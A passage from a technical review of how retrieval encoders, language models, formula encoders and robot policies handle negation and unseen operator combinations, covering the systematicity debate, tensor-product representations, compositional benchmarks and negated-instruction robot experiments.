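*NSFL* (2026) repairs the score at search time. If S(q, d) is the similarity of document d to a negated query q, and q⁺ is the same query without the negation, the corrected score is

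2S(q, d) − S(q⁺, d) = S(q, d) + (S(q, d) − S(q⁺, d)).

The term in brackets is the small effect of the negation, and the correction doubles it. This raised NevIR pair accuracy by 19 to 25 per cent. Like Pokhrel and colleagues' method, the correction requires identifying the negation first. That step can fail in English, but a parser does it exactly for a formula.

### Models that react to negation and still answer wrongly

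*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a …" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …". The test compared the probabilities each model assigned to two candidate answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The models chose correctly on 92 to 97 per cent of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated ones.

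Adding "not" shifted the probabilities towards the correct answer in 95 to 98 per cent of pairs, but often by too little to change which answer was more probable. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that commonly occur with the subject whether or not the prompt is negated. When they stopped those layers from using the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent.

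Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Commercial models also did this, Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 per cent. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

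In the four open models examined more closely, negation suppressed the original answer and promoted a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris. In one model, negation changed the internal state at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the question, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85. Subtracting that direction restored the original answer in up to 49 per cent of cases. A shared direction can signal that the prompt contains a negation, but it cannot by itself specify what the negation applies to.

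The questions are odd, which probably inflates the failure rate. Hardly anyone asks for a city that is not the capital of Spain, and a model that treats the "not" as a mistake will answer "Madrid". In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) used a more natural instruction and found a similar pattern in one open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the model was told not to use a particular word, it used the word in 5 per cent of samples if the word had been an unlikely answer, and in 44 per cent if it had been a very likely one.

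In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 23 models whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" take an action, along with two conditional versions of each question. By their measure, open models were 2.2 times as inconsistent as commercial ones. But the measure itself mishandles scope, because it treats disagreeing with "should not" as equivalent to agreeing with "should". Someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required will reject both statements without contradiction. Similarly, denying "always not p" gives "at some point p", not "always p". Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore come from models reasonably judging an action to be optional.

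### When the prompt defines "not"

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, reported very different results in September 2026. Their test presents a list of rules in words, such as "e is true if f is not true" and "f is true if e is not true", and asks whether some statement holds. "Not" here means that the rules do not establish the statement, which leaves room for disagreement when rules refer to each other in a circle. In this example, either e or f can be true, but not both. The answer to "is e true?" then depends on the convention:

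- yes, if one consistent solution is enough;
- no, if e has to be true in every consistent solution;
- undefined, if the convention allows a third value.

Under a fourth convention, used by the programming language Prolog, the search for an answer never ends. Bao and colleagues named the convention in the prompt and had logic solvers compute the correct answers for 120 rule sets, each with chains of negations.

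Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer right under all four conventions. The three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, scored between 31 and 74 per cent depending on the model and convention. Each question had two or three possible answers, so the lowest of these scores are no better than guessing. The open models also changed their answers in more than half of the tests where only the order of the rules differed.

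Claude Sonnet 5 handled nested negations perfectly in one study and repeated "Madrid"-type answers in about 40 per cent of cases in the other. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Bao and colleagues specified what "not" meant, and their rules about abstract statements gave the model no familiar answer to repeat. The frontier models also worked through the problem in writing. The two studies do not separate these explanations, but they do rule out the idea that current language models simply cannot process negation.

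### What carries over to encoders of formulas

Encoders of formulas have the same difficulty with small edits. Adding or moving one symbol can reverse a rule while leaving most of the input unchanged, and an encoder will learn to respond strongly to such edits only if its training rewards it. The problem should be milder for short formulas, because the negation is one of only three symbols in G¬p, while NevIR's paragraphs average about 115 words.

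Both also have skewed training data. MS MARCO contains little negation, and the training formulas for LTL2Action and *TeLoGraF* have it in only a few positions. The failure to transfer between NevIR and ExcluIR suggests that adding one kind of negated rule will not teach an encoder the others. For formulas, though, this is easy to fix, because a program can generate any number of minimal pairs with negation in every position and check their meanings exactly. Truong and colleagues, who worked with sentences, had to filter out generated ones that did not contradict the original.

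In the earlier example of ¬FO, the familiar fragment FO could send the robot to the hazard, much as "capital of Spain" prompts the familiar answer "Madrid". Rewriting the formula removes the fragment, but English sentences cannot be rewritten as reliably.

A formula encoder may still separate a rule from its negation even though sentence encoders score poorly, because the two can have different training objectives. In Cao's example, the negation scored as more similar to the original sentence than the paraphrase did. Candussio and colleagues' STL encoder placed equivalent formulas much closer together than formulas that only looked alike. This shows that an encoder can learn to rank meaning above wording, though it is little evidence of how an encoder handles a negation that moves within a formula.

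The benchmarks also mostly test whether a negation is present, whereas G¬p and ¬Gp each contain one negation and differ only in its scope. ScoNe comes closest to testing that difference. Some of NevIR's paragraph pairs also differ in the scope of a negation, but the published scores do not separate them from pairs in which one paragraph lacks the negation.

The problems that idiom and ambiguity cause in English sentences do not arise in formulas. In English, "no doubt" affirms what follows, a "grounded" plane is not flying even though the phrase has no negative word, and "do not enter the red zone and the blue zone" may forbid entering either zone or only being in both. In a formula, ¬ has one meaning and the syntax tree fixes its scope. Whoever translates the sentence into a formula still has to choose between ¬(a ∧ b) and ¬a ∧ ¬b, but the encoder does not.

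In Bao and colleagues' test, "not" can mean that nothing establishes a statement. The same ambiguity arises when the robot acts, because the automata described earlier treat a missing detection of p as ¬p, however well the encoder preserves ¬p.

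## The systematicity debate and unseen combinations of operators

No training set can contain every rule that a controller might receive, so an encoder has to handle combinations of operators and propositions that are missing from its training data. Suppose its training rules include G¬p ("never p") for every zone but ¬Gp ("not always p") for only some zones. The encoder then has to generalize to ¬Gp for the other zones. Researchers began arguing in the 1980s about whether neural networks can generalize in this way.

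### The argument of 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network could produce human thought only by implementing a system of symbols. Their argument starts from the observation that mental abilities come in groups. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity and contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

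Symbol systems are systematic by default because they build related sentences from the same parts by the same rules. A program that evaluates temporal formulas has one clause for ¬ and one for G, and each clause applies to any formula in its operator's scope. A program that can evaluate G¬p can therefore also evaluate ¬Gp, unless the programmer adds an exception.

In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss, each node stands for a whole thought. A network can have a node for "P and Q and R" without having one for "P and Q", and even if it has both, it may infer P from only one of them. It could infer P from premises with one, three or five parts but not from premises with two, four or six. Fodor and Pylyshyn call minds with arbitrary gaps like these "punctate", and hold that no such minds exist.

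The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lays the argument out in premises, which condense to five:

1. Thinking involves mental states that represent things.
2. It is a psychological law that thought is systematic.
3. A theory of the mind has to explain why this law holds. Showing that systematic minds are possible is not enough.
4. The only explanation is that complex thoughts consist of symbols that keep their meanings from one thought to the next.
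5. A network theory that accepts this explanation describes how brains implement a symbol system. A network theory that rejects it leaves the law unexplained.

According to the argument, a network can be systematic, but the same kind of network can equally well be unsystematic, so being a network does not explain why any mind is systematic.

### Objections and replies

Some philosophers, including Patricia and Paul Churchland, reject premise 1 and expect a mature science of the mind to do without representations. That objection does not apply to rule encoders, because their designers intend the embedding to represent the rule.

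Others think premise 2 exaggerates how systematic people are. David Rumelhart and James McClelland made a related point about unlimited competence, noting that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that such sentences overload memory, and that people easily follow other deeply nested sentences, such as those in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. For a controller, premise 2 is a requirement that engineers impose, so it does not depend on how people think.

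Premise 3 led to the sharpest exchange. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin wrote in 1990 that a designer can wire a network so that it can represent "a loves b" if and only if it can represent "b loves a", but can just as easily wire it to pair "a loves b" with an unrelated thought. Chalmers (1993) answered in *Connectionism and compositionality* that the same is true of the brain, which would lose its systematicity if it were wired differently. In his view, the law requires only that brains become systematic across the range of normal upbringings. He acknowledged that nobody had explained how development would produce a systematic network. For rule encoders, training takes the place of development, and experimenters can repeat it with new starting weights and new samples of rules to measure how reliably it produces a systematic encoder.

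David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick challenged premise 4 by proposing that evolution explains systematicity without structured representations. Training could play a similar role for an encoder, but only through the rules in the training data. If none of those rules puts ¬ above G, training does not reward the encoder for getting that order right.

Chalmers also objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks proves too much. No step exempts networks that implement symbol systems, so the argument would rule those out too, although everyone agrees that such networks are possible. He traced the error to their assumption that a pattern spread over many units behaves like a single node.

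He supported this with an experiment in which one network compressed sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into 13 numbers each. A second network learned to turn the numbers for an active sentence directly into those for its passive version, without first recovering the words. After training on 75 of the 125 pairs, it transformed all 50 remaining active sentences correctly. However, the first network had trained on all 250 sentences, so only the second network was tested on unseen inputs. To test a rule encoder properly, experimenters have to keep the test rules out of the encoder's training as well as the policy's.

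*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks proposed as answers to the systematicity challenge, including those of Chalmers and Paul Smolensky, and finds it generally unclear whether they succeed.

### Tensor products

Smolensky's answer was a way of storing symbols and their positions in a single vector. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, says that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The tensor product v ⊗ r of two vectors is the list of all products of a coordinate of v with a coordinate of r. To encode a string, take the tensor product of each symbol's vector with the vector for its position, then add up the results:

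e(G¬p) = v(G) ⊗ r₁ + v(¬) ⊗ r₂ + v(p) ⊗ r₃

e(¬Gp) = v(¬) ⊗ r₁ + v(G) ⊗ r₂ + v(p) ⊗ r₃

Suppose the symbol vectors are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others), and so are the position vectors. If each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each coordinate of the embedding shows whether a given symbol is in a given position.

| Rule | G in 1 | G in 2 | G in 3 | ¬ in 1 | ¬ in 2 | ¬ in 3 | p in 1 | p in 2 | p in 3 |
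|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G¬p | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬Gp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two vectors share a single 1, for p in third position, so their dot product is 1. Each has length √3, so their cosine similarity is 1/(√3 × √3) = 1/3, compared with 1 for a bag of tokens.

A network can also recover the symbols. Multiplying the embedding by r₂ removes every term except the one for the second position, leaving v(¬) for G¬p and v(G) for ¬Gp. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky notes that the position vectors need only be linearly independent for exact recovery, not perpendicular. Linear independence means that no position vector is a weighted sum of the others.

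In this scheme, e(¬φ) is easy to compute from e(φ) by shifting every symbol one place to the right and adding v(¬) ⊗ r₁. The same operation works for every φ that leaves room for another symbol, so the function N that compositionality requires exists by construction. The scheme needs a moderate number of coordinates, 16 × 40 = 640 for rules of up to 40 symbols from an alphabet of 16.

However, the scheme preserves notation rather than meaning. G¬p and ¬Fp are equivalent, but they also share only the p in third position, so their cosine is 1/3 as well. Swapping two neighbouring symbols, which separates G¬p widely from ¬Gp, makes little difference in a long rule. In a rule of n different symbols, the swap leaves n − 2 of the terms unchanged, so by the same calculation the cosine is (n − 2)/n, which is 0.95 for 40 symbols.

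Another drawback of perpendicular position vectors is that they make "¬ in first position" and "¬ in second position" completely unrelated, so what a linear reader learns about one does not carry over to the other. Overlapping position vectors allow some of that learning to carry over, but they also make the minimal pair, G¬p and ¬Gp, more similar. If r₁ and r₂ have a cosine of c, the cosine between the two rules is (1 + 2c)/3, which is 0.93 at c = 0.9. At c = 1 the positions no longer differ, and the two rules have the same embedding, as they would in a bag of tokens.

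Fodor and McLaughlin accepted that such vectors have parts "in an extended sense", but denied that these parts can function as symbols, because they are not literally present whenever the whole is. Chalmers's network is a counterexample to the claim that operations on such vectors cannot be sensitive to structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murat Aydede took a middle position, holding that a network with operations like these is still a symbol system in the broad sense. Engineers don't need to settle whether it is a symbol system, because a controller's safety depends on whether the policy uses the structure correctly.

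### Behaviour and representation

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. A system has behavioural systematicity if it handles the related combinations correctly. It has representational systematicity if its internal states are built from reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerns representations, but most machine-learning benchmarks measure only behaviour.

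Either can occur without the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, describe a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A table that lists all four with their meanings covers the language perfectly, but nothing about the table explains why it contains all four. Vegner and colleagues describe the opposite case, taken from work by Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in which a transformer learned a task that combined hidden variables. The experimenters could read those variables from its internal activity, but on unfamiliar combinations the transformer did not use them and failed.

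A safety claim is about behaviour. If a controller will only ever receive four rules, a table with four correct entries is enough, and no deeper explanation is needed. For larger sets, nobody can test every rule, so a claim that covers untested rules needs some reason to expect that good behaviour on the tested ones will carry over. Evidence about representations can provide such a reason, but only together with evidence that the policy acts on those representations.

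### SCAN and COGS

The best-known early benchmark is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. It consists of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and a network has to translate each into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps. In the hardest test, one word appears in training only on its own, and the network then has to combine it with words such as "twice". When that word was "jump", the best recurrent network got about 1 per cent of the new commands right.

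Vegner and colleagues grade such tests on a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994:

- weak systematicity covers new combinations in which every word stands in a position it already occupied in training;
- quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses;
- strong systematicity covers words in positions they never occupied in training.

By this standard, SCAN's random split is easy. Even with 98 per cent of the data held out, each test command without an "and" also appears in the training set, on average eight times, either as a whole command or as part of one. The split that holds out a word is meant to test strong systematicity, though without nesting. But Vegner and colleagues cite work showing that models can do well on SCAN by using simple modelling tricks, without structured representations, so a high score is weak evidence that a model has such representations.

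COGS, a benchmark that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, tests how well networks translate English sentences into logical forms. Its generalisation set includes nouns used as objects after appearing only as subjects in training, phrases such as "on the plate" attached to a subject for the first time, and deeper nesting than in training. Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences of familiar kinds but only 16 to 35 per cent on the generalisation set.

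Part of that failure came from the output format. A revised version, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols and an accidental link between a word's position and the number of its variable. It kept the meanings unchanged, yet the same kinds of network did much better on new structures. Rule encoders could score low for a similar reason. For instance, if every held-out rule is also longer than any training rule, a failure may reflect length rather than operator order.

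### Meta-learning for compositionality

In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer can meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge after suitable training. Their procedure, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on 100,000 episodes, each based on a small artificial language. The input lists some phrases with their meanings and ends with a new phrase to interpret. Some nonsense words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on discs. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. In the main test, one colour word appears in the examples only by itself, and the network has to combine it with the operations. The weights do not change during testing, so the network must infer each language from the examples in its input.

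Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined the best-performing version of the network, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the examples from the original test but replaced the phrase the network had to interpret with 100 random phrases, then tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network interpreted 51 phrases correctly under all assignments, 24 under some and 25 under none.

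The critics examined phrases of the form "x surround y after z thrice", which means three discs of colour z followed by a y between two x's. The network handled these phrases when all three colours were the held-out one, but when x was a familiar colour, it was right in 46 per cent of cases. Lake suggested to the critics that the order of the examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised the figure to 64 per cent, so order explains part of the failure. Between 45 and 61 per cent of the remaining errors, depending on the order, fit a scope mistake in which "surround" applies to everything after it.

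The choice of colour also mattered, though it should have been irrelevant. In the original order, accuracy on these phrases was 62 per cent when green was the held-out colour and 16 per cent when yellow was. The network also failed completely on rules slightly outside its training range. Training had covered operations that produce two to eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. It failed outside this range even when the examples contained the answer and the network only had to copy it.

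Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the original test was. If one ignores the choice of words and colours, 179 of the 200 validation episodes use a combination of operations that also occurs in training. In its three worst episodes, the network answered only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of queries correctly. In the worst of these, it confused "twice" with "thrice", apparently because the only example of "twice" also contained "thrice".

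Despite these failures, an ordinary transformer did learn to interpret many new phrases from a few examples, and the three worst episodes are not typical. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better on the new phrases, but they did not test this. The failures do undermine the inference that a model that succeeds on familiar patterns will also succeed on neighbouring ones. A safety claim about untested rules would rely on that inference.

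The procedure still contains a useful idea for rule encoders. If a trainer randomly reassigns the zone names in every episode, no zone is consistently paired with particular operators. The encoder can then no longer learn that people always prohibit zone 16, and has to use the operators to distinguish G¬p from ¬Gp.

### More data and larger models

Variety in training does not automatically help a network generalise. Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network with different mixtures of operations. When they spread training evenly over operations of every length from two to eight, the network struggled to generalise at all. When they left out length four, it could not reliably handle that length, although it had trained on both shorter and longer operations. An encoder trained on rules with varied nesting depths or numbers of zones may therefore fail on values missing from the middle of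 the range.

Lake and Baroni found mixed results from scale alone. GPT-4 scored 58 per cent on their task despite its enormous and varied training data. But that model is now several generations old, and the frontier models that Bao and colleagues tested handled chains of negations without error.

This is limited evidence about rule encoders. The frontier models worked through the problem in writing, whereas a rule encoder usually produces its vector in one pass. Outsiders also do not know what the frontier models were trained on, so they cannot tell which combinations were new. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be restricted to models whose training data the experimenter controls. Rule encoders usually meet that condition because their designers generate the training formulas themselves.

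### A held-out test of operator order

With 20 zones, an experimenter could train an encoder and a second network on G¬p for all 20 zones and on ¬Gp for 15, then test them on ¬Gp for the other five. The second network receives the rule's embedding and a trace, and predicts whether the trace satisfies the rule. The three traces from the start of this discussion are enough to identify the main errors.

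| No hazard | One hazard | Hazard at every step | Rule that the answers fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | ¬Gp, the correct one |
| true | false | false | G¬p, the order seen in training for this zone |
| false | false | true | Gp, with the negation lost |

The traces should also include visits to other zones, so that an encoder that confuses the zones also produces errors. To test a policy instead of a reader, the experimenter can give it a goal whose shortest route crosses the zone once. G¬p then requires a detour, while ¬Gp only allows one, so a detour under ¬Gp counts as a mistake only if the policy also earns a reward for speed.

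An encoder can provide evidence about systematicity only if it gets the training rules right, so those results come first. A bag of tokens does not, because it cannot distinguish G¬p from ¬Gp and gives them the same answer even on the 15 zones where it trained on both.

Tensor products make a definite prediction. For any two zones p and q, with q held out,

e(¬Gq) = e(¬Gp) + e(G¬q) − e(G¬p),

because every symbol-and-position term on the right either cancels or appears on the left. Suppose that a linear reader has to decide whether a rule tolerates a single visit to its zone, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. If the reader fits the training rules exactly, its score for ¬Gq must be 1 + (−1) − (−1) = 1, which is correct. One zone with both orders in training is enough to settle all the others. If each rule instead has its own unrelated vector, as in a list, a reader can fit the training rules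 perfectly and give any answer at all for ¬Gq. This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's contrast between lists and structured sets in miniature.

The guarantee holds only for linear readers, which are too weak for many rules. Suppose a linear reader scores whether a formula affirms p, with blanks filling unused positions. It learns +1 for p, and −1 for ¬p whether the negation is in the first or second position. Its score for ¬¬p must then be the sum of the two ¬p scores minus the score for p, or −1 + (−1) − 1 = −3, when it should be positive. A reader with hidden layers can solve this problem, but it can also fit all the training rules and still be wrong about ¬Gq.

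A tree-structured encoder is not guaranteed to handle unseen combinations of operators either. In training, a TreeLSTM applied its function for G only to ¬q. To encode ¬Gq, it must apply that function to q and then apply its function for ¬ to the result, and neither function received those input vectors in training.

An experimenter can locate a failure by training a linear classifier to read the operator order from the embeddings of the training rules, then applying it to the embeddings of the held-out rules.

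| Classifier reads the order | Controller behaves correctly | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the encoder carries the order over to new zones, and the policy may be using it |
| yes | no | the embedding contains the order, but the policy does not use it properly |
| no | yes | the embedding stores the order in a form that the classifier misses |
| no | no | the encoder has lost the order for new zones |

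The first row includes the word "may" because a classifier can find information that plays no part in a network's decisions, as Vegner and colleagues point out. An experimenter can test directly whether the policy uses the information by replacing e(¬Gq) with e(¬Gp) + e(G¬q) − e(G¬p). If the policy then behaves as ¬Gq requires, and reverts when the experimenter removes the difference between the two operator orders, it is using a component that the rules share.

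Five test zones are too few for a single run, because an encoder that guessed on the one-hazard trace would get all five right once in 32 runs. The experimenter can address this by rotating the held-out zones and repeating the training with new starting weights. This also tests whether training reliably produces systematic encoders, as Chalmers's reply requires. The experimenter can also vary the number of zones that appear with ¬Gp in training. A systematic encoder should succeed on the remaining zones after training on a few, while one that learns rules individually will need nearly all of them.

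The reverse experiment matters more for safety because it tests for the dangerous confusion, acting on ¬Gp when the rule is G¬p. Its training data include ¬Gp for all 20 zones but omit G¬p for five.

Both versions test only weak systematicity, since ¬, G and every zone appear in training in the same positions as in the test. A failure would therefore be serious, but a pass would be little evidence that the encoder handles nested rules such as F(a ∧ ¬Gp). The strong version omits ¬ above G from training. Testing an encoder trained on *TeLoGraF*'s formulas with ¬ above G would be the strong version, because those formulas never place ¬ above a temporal operator.

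## How controllers act on negated and nested rules

A rule's embedding affects safety only through the actions that the policy takes. If two rules have similar embeddings, the policy may be unable to treat them very differently. Suppose that, for any fixed observation o, the policy's action changes by at most L times the change in the embedding:

‖π(o, e) − π(o, e′)‖ ≤ L‖e − e′‖.

If the embeddings of two rules lie a distance ε apart, the policy's actions for them differ by at most Lε.

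Suppose an encoder produces unit vectors and gives G¬p ("never enter the red zone") and ¬Gp ("do not stay there the whole time") a cosine similarity of 0.98, the value calculated earlier for ten-step runs with a hazard at one step in a thousand. Unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so ε = √0.04 = 0.2. If the action is a heading that the robot keeps until it has passed the zone, and L is 50 degrees per unit of distance, the headings for the two rules differ by at most 10 degrees.

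If a circular red zone with a one-metre radius lies on the direct route to the goal, with its centre two metres ahead, the robot has to turn at least 30 degrees to miss it, because sin 30° = 1/2. If the robot drives straight under ¬Gp, which allows a visit, it turns at most 10 degrees under G¬p, so it enters the zone.

L has to be at least 150 for the policy to get both headings right. Training can produce such a policy, since larger weights make a network more sensitive, but the network becomes more sensitive to every difference between embeddings, including meaningless ones. Candussio and colleagues' encoder gave equivalent formulas an average cosine of 0.966, or a distance of about 0.26. With L at 150, the bound allows a policy using those embeddings to choose headings up to 39 degrees apart for two wordings of the same rule.

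The bound applies to single actions, so small differences can add up when a robot corrects its heading at every step. It also assumes that actions vary continuously. In a grid world, it limits how much the policy's scores for "left" and "right" can change, but a tiny change can reverse the choice when the scores are nearly equal. Close embeddings therefore suggest that the policy may confuse the rules, but they prove it only when L is low.

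Embeddings that are far apart do not guarantee different behavior. A policy that ignores its rule input has an L of zero and acts the same however far apart the embeddings are. A policy can also change its actions sharply when a rule is negated and still do the wrong thing.

### Finding something that is not a box

The founding experiment on negation in trained agents had this outcome. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) placed an agent in a simulated 3D room with two objects. When told to "find a box", the agent earned a reward for approaching the box and keeping its gaze on it. When told to "find a not box", it had to do the same with the other object. In training, the positive instruction was used with every object, and the negated instruction with only some of them. The agent was then tested on negated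 instructions for the rest.

| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on these objects | Accuracy on held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Guessing between the two objects gives 50 per cent, so after training on six words the agent did worse than chance. But it was not simply ignoring "not", or it would have gone to the forbidden object nearly every time and scored close to zero. Its perfect training score also shows that the network distinguished "box" from "not box" for the six words it had practised.

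Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent learned "not box" as a name for the other training objects, which would not help it interpret "not" with a new word. But the agent had practised going to the new object on positive instructions, which may be why it went there more than half the time.

The same agent did much better with verbs. After learning to find every object and lift some of them, it lifted the others with near-perfect accuracy. It also put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90 per cent accuracy when it had only practised lifting them, so clumsy movement can't explain its failure with "not". Training on more words made that failure less common, perhaps because a hundred separate lists are harder to memorise than six, but the agent still failed on more than a fifth of the held-out negations.

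León, Shanahan and Belardinelli got negation to generalise from only six training objects (*Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). They used two grid worlds and instructions such as "copper∼" ("reach something other than copper"). In their test, each map contained one object worth +1 and one worth −1. "Reliable" instructions pointed to the good object and "deceptive" ones to the bad object, so an agent that follows instructions should score high on reliable instructions and low on deceptive ones. The table gives the scores for negated instructions about new objects, on a scale where a random walker scores 1.

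| Vision network | First world, reliable | First world, deceptive | MiniGrid, reliable | MiniGrid, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Atari network | 3.82 | 3.81 | 2.83 | 0.44 |
| Residual network | 3.52 | 3.49 | 3.02 | 2.97 |
| Network aligned with the grid | 2.20 | 0.44 | 2.01 | 0.41 |

The aligned network, which produces exactly one output cell for each tile of the map, was the only one of the three to follow negated instructions in both worlds. The Atari network, whose filters partly fit MiniGrid's tiles, also followed them in MiniGrid. In the first world, the Atari network ignored the instructions but earned far more reward than the aligned network. An agent can score well by reaching every object quickly, so ranking the two by total reward would have put them in the wrong order.

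"Six" is the number of objects. The agents trained on 42 instructions, including positive instructions and choices such as "copper or iron". In the first world, the instruction was also a picture of the object, so an agent could follow a negation about an unfamiliar object by going to the tile that didn't match the picture. The aligned network's results also varied widely, with a mean of 2.20 and a standard deviation of 1.30 over five runs.

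León and colleagues attribute the conflict with Hill's results to how long the agents trained. For a residual network trained with 20 objects, they compared the final weights with the weights that did best on a separate validation set of objects.

| Instructions and weights | Reliable | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, end of training | 3.08 | 1.34 |
| Positive, chosen by validation | 3.30 | 1.10 |
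| Negated, end of training | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| Negated, chosen by validation | 3.09 | 1.26 |

Further training hardly changed the agent's response to positive instructions, but it reversed the response to negated ones. Early stopping therefore explains at least part of the difference between the two studies, though it may not explain all of it, because León and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in Hill's 3D room.

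In both studies, "not x" is the goal of reaching something other than x. An agent that stands still fails "copper∼" but obeys G¬copper, the rule never to touch copper. In León and colleagues' formal definition, a run that touches copper and then reaches iron satisfies "copper∼", although the agent loses reward for the mistake. Good scores on these tasks are evidence that an agent can pick the right target, but not that it can avoid a hazard while doing something else.

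### Robot arms and negated instructions

Large pretrained robot models have the same weakness. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces NegaBench, ten simulated scenarios for a two-armed robot. The instructions exclude an object, an attribute, a place or a comparison ("not the nearest one"), or several of these at once. The researchers first fine-tuned three vision-language-action models on affirmative instructions only, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 performed best. An episode counts as a success only if the robot completes the task and respects the exclusion.

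| Model | Affirmative instructions | Negated instructions | Negated, with added layers | Negated, after training on negated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.09% | 1.05% | 57.75% | 68.85% |
| π0 | 68.20% | 15.40% | 63.30% | 71.25% |
| π0.5 | 92.77% | 2.60% | 88.45% | 88.60% |

Most of the gap between the first two columns comes from failing to follow the negation. π0.5 succeeded at the same kinds of movement in the same scenes more than 90 per cent of the time. Its fine-tuning data included "Pick up the drink that is red", and the test included "Pick up the drink that is not red". On the two tasks that excluded an attribute, it succeeded in 0.5 per cent of trials.

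The repair, NegaAlign, leaves the original model frozen and inserts small trainable layers into its vision-language part. For π0.5 these have 11.6 million parameters, against 3.7 billion in the whole model. Each added layer works as follows:

1. It compresses the instruction into a short vector, with 224 numbers for content and 32 for polarity.
2. From the polarity numbers it computes a gate, which training pushes towards 1 for negated instructions and 0 for affirmative ones.
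3. A small network maps the content of the negated instruction to that of an affirmative instruction that would satisfy it.
4. The layer shifts the model's representation of the instruction in that direction, in proportion to the gate.

Training uses triples of instructions, such as "not red", "green" (which satisfies it) and "red" (which it excludes). The frozen model processes the same image with the "green" and "red" instructions, and the parts of its visual representation that differ most show where the choice between green and red matters. The added layers learn to make the representation under "not red" match the one under "green" in those parts. This requires no demonstrations of negated tasks.

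An ablation by Li and colleagues is a clear case of a policy failing to use information it has. When they trained the layers without the visual matching, the layers still learned to recognise negation and shift the instruction towards an acceptable one, but success on negated instructions was only 21.35 per cent. In π0.5, the instruction affects the actions almost entirely through the visual representation. Blocking the action module's direct access to the text made little difference, but blocking the image's access to the text left the robot unable to distinguish the satisfying instruction from the excluded one.

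The gate matters because success on affirmative instructions fell to 40.52 per cent in an ungated version, although that version succeeded on 86.65 per cent of negated ones.

Li and colleagues also used a separate language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to rewrite instructions before π0.5 received them. With this step, π0.5 reached 55.70 per cent on negated instructions. The rewriter dropped the prohibition from "place any food except the chips on the plate", turning it into "place any food on the plate". A program that pushes negations inwards in a formula cannot drop a prohibition in this way.

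The 88.45 per cent is not evidence that the model handles unseen negations, because the benchmark tests the same 13 negated instructions that the added layers were trained on. The scenes vary between trials, but the paper reports no results for any other negated instruction. For 11 of the 13, only one alternative in the training data satisfies the instruction, so a layer could memorise that "not red" means "green", much as Hill's agent seems to have memorised lists of objects. Such a layer might fail if a blue drink replaced the green one.

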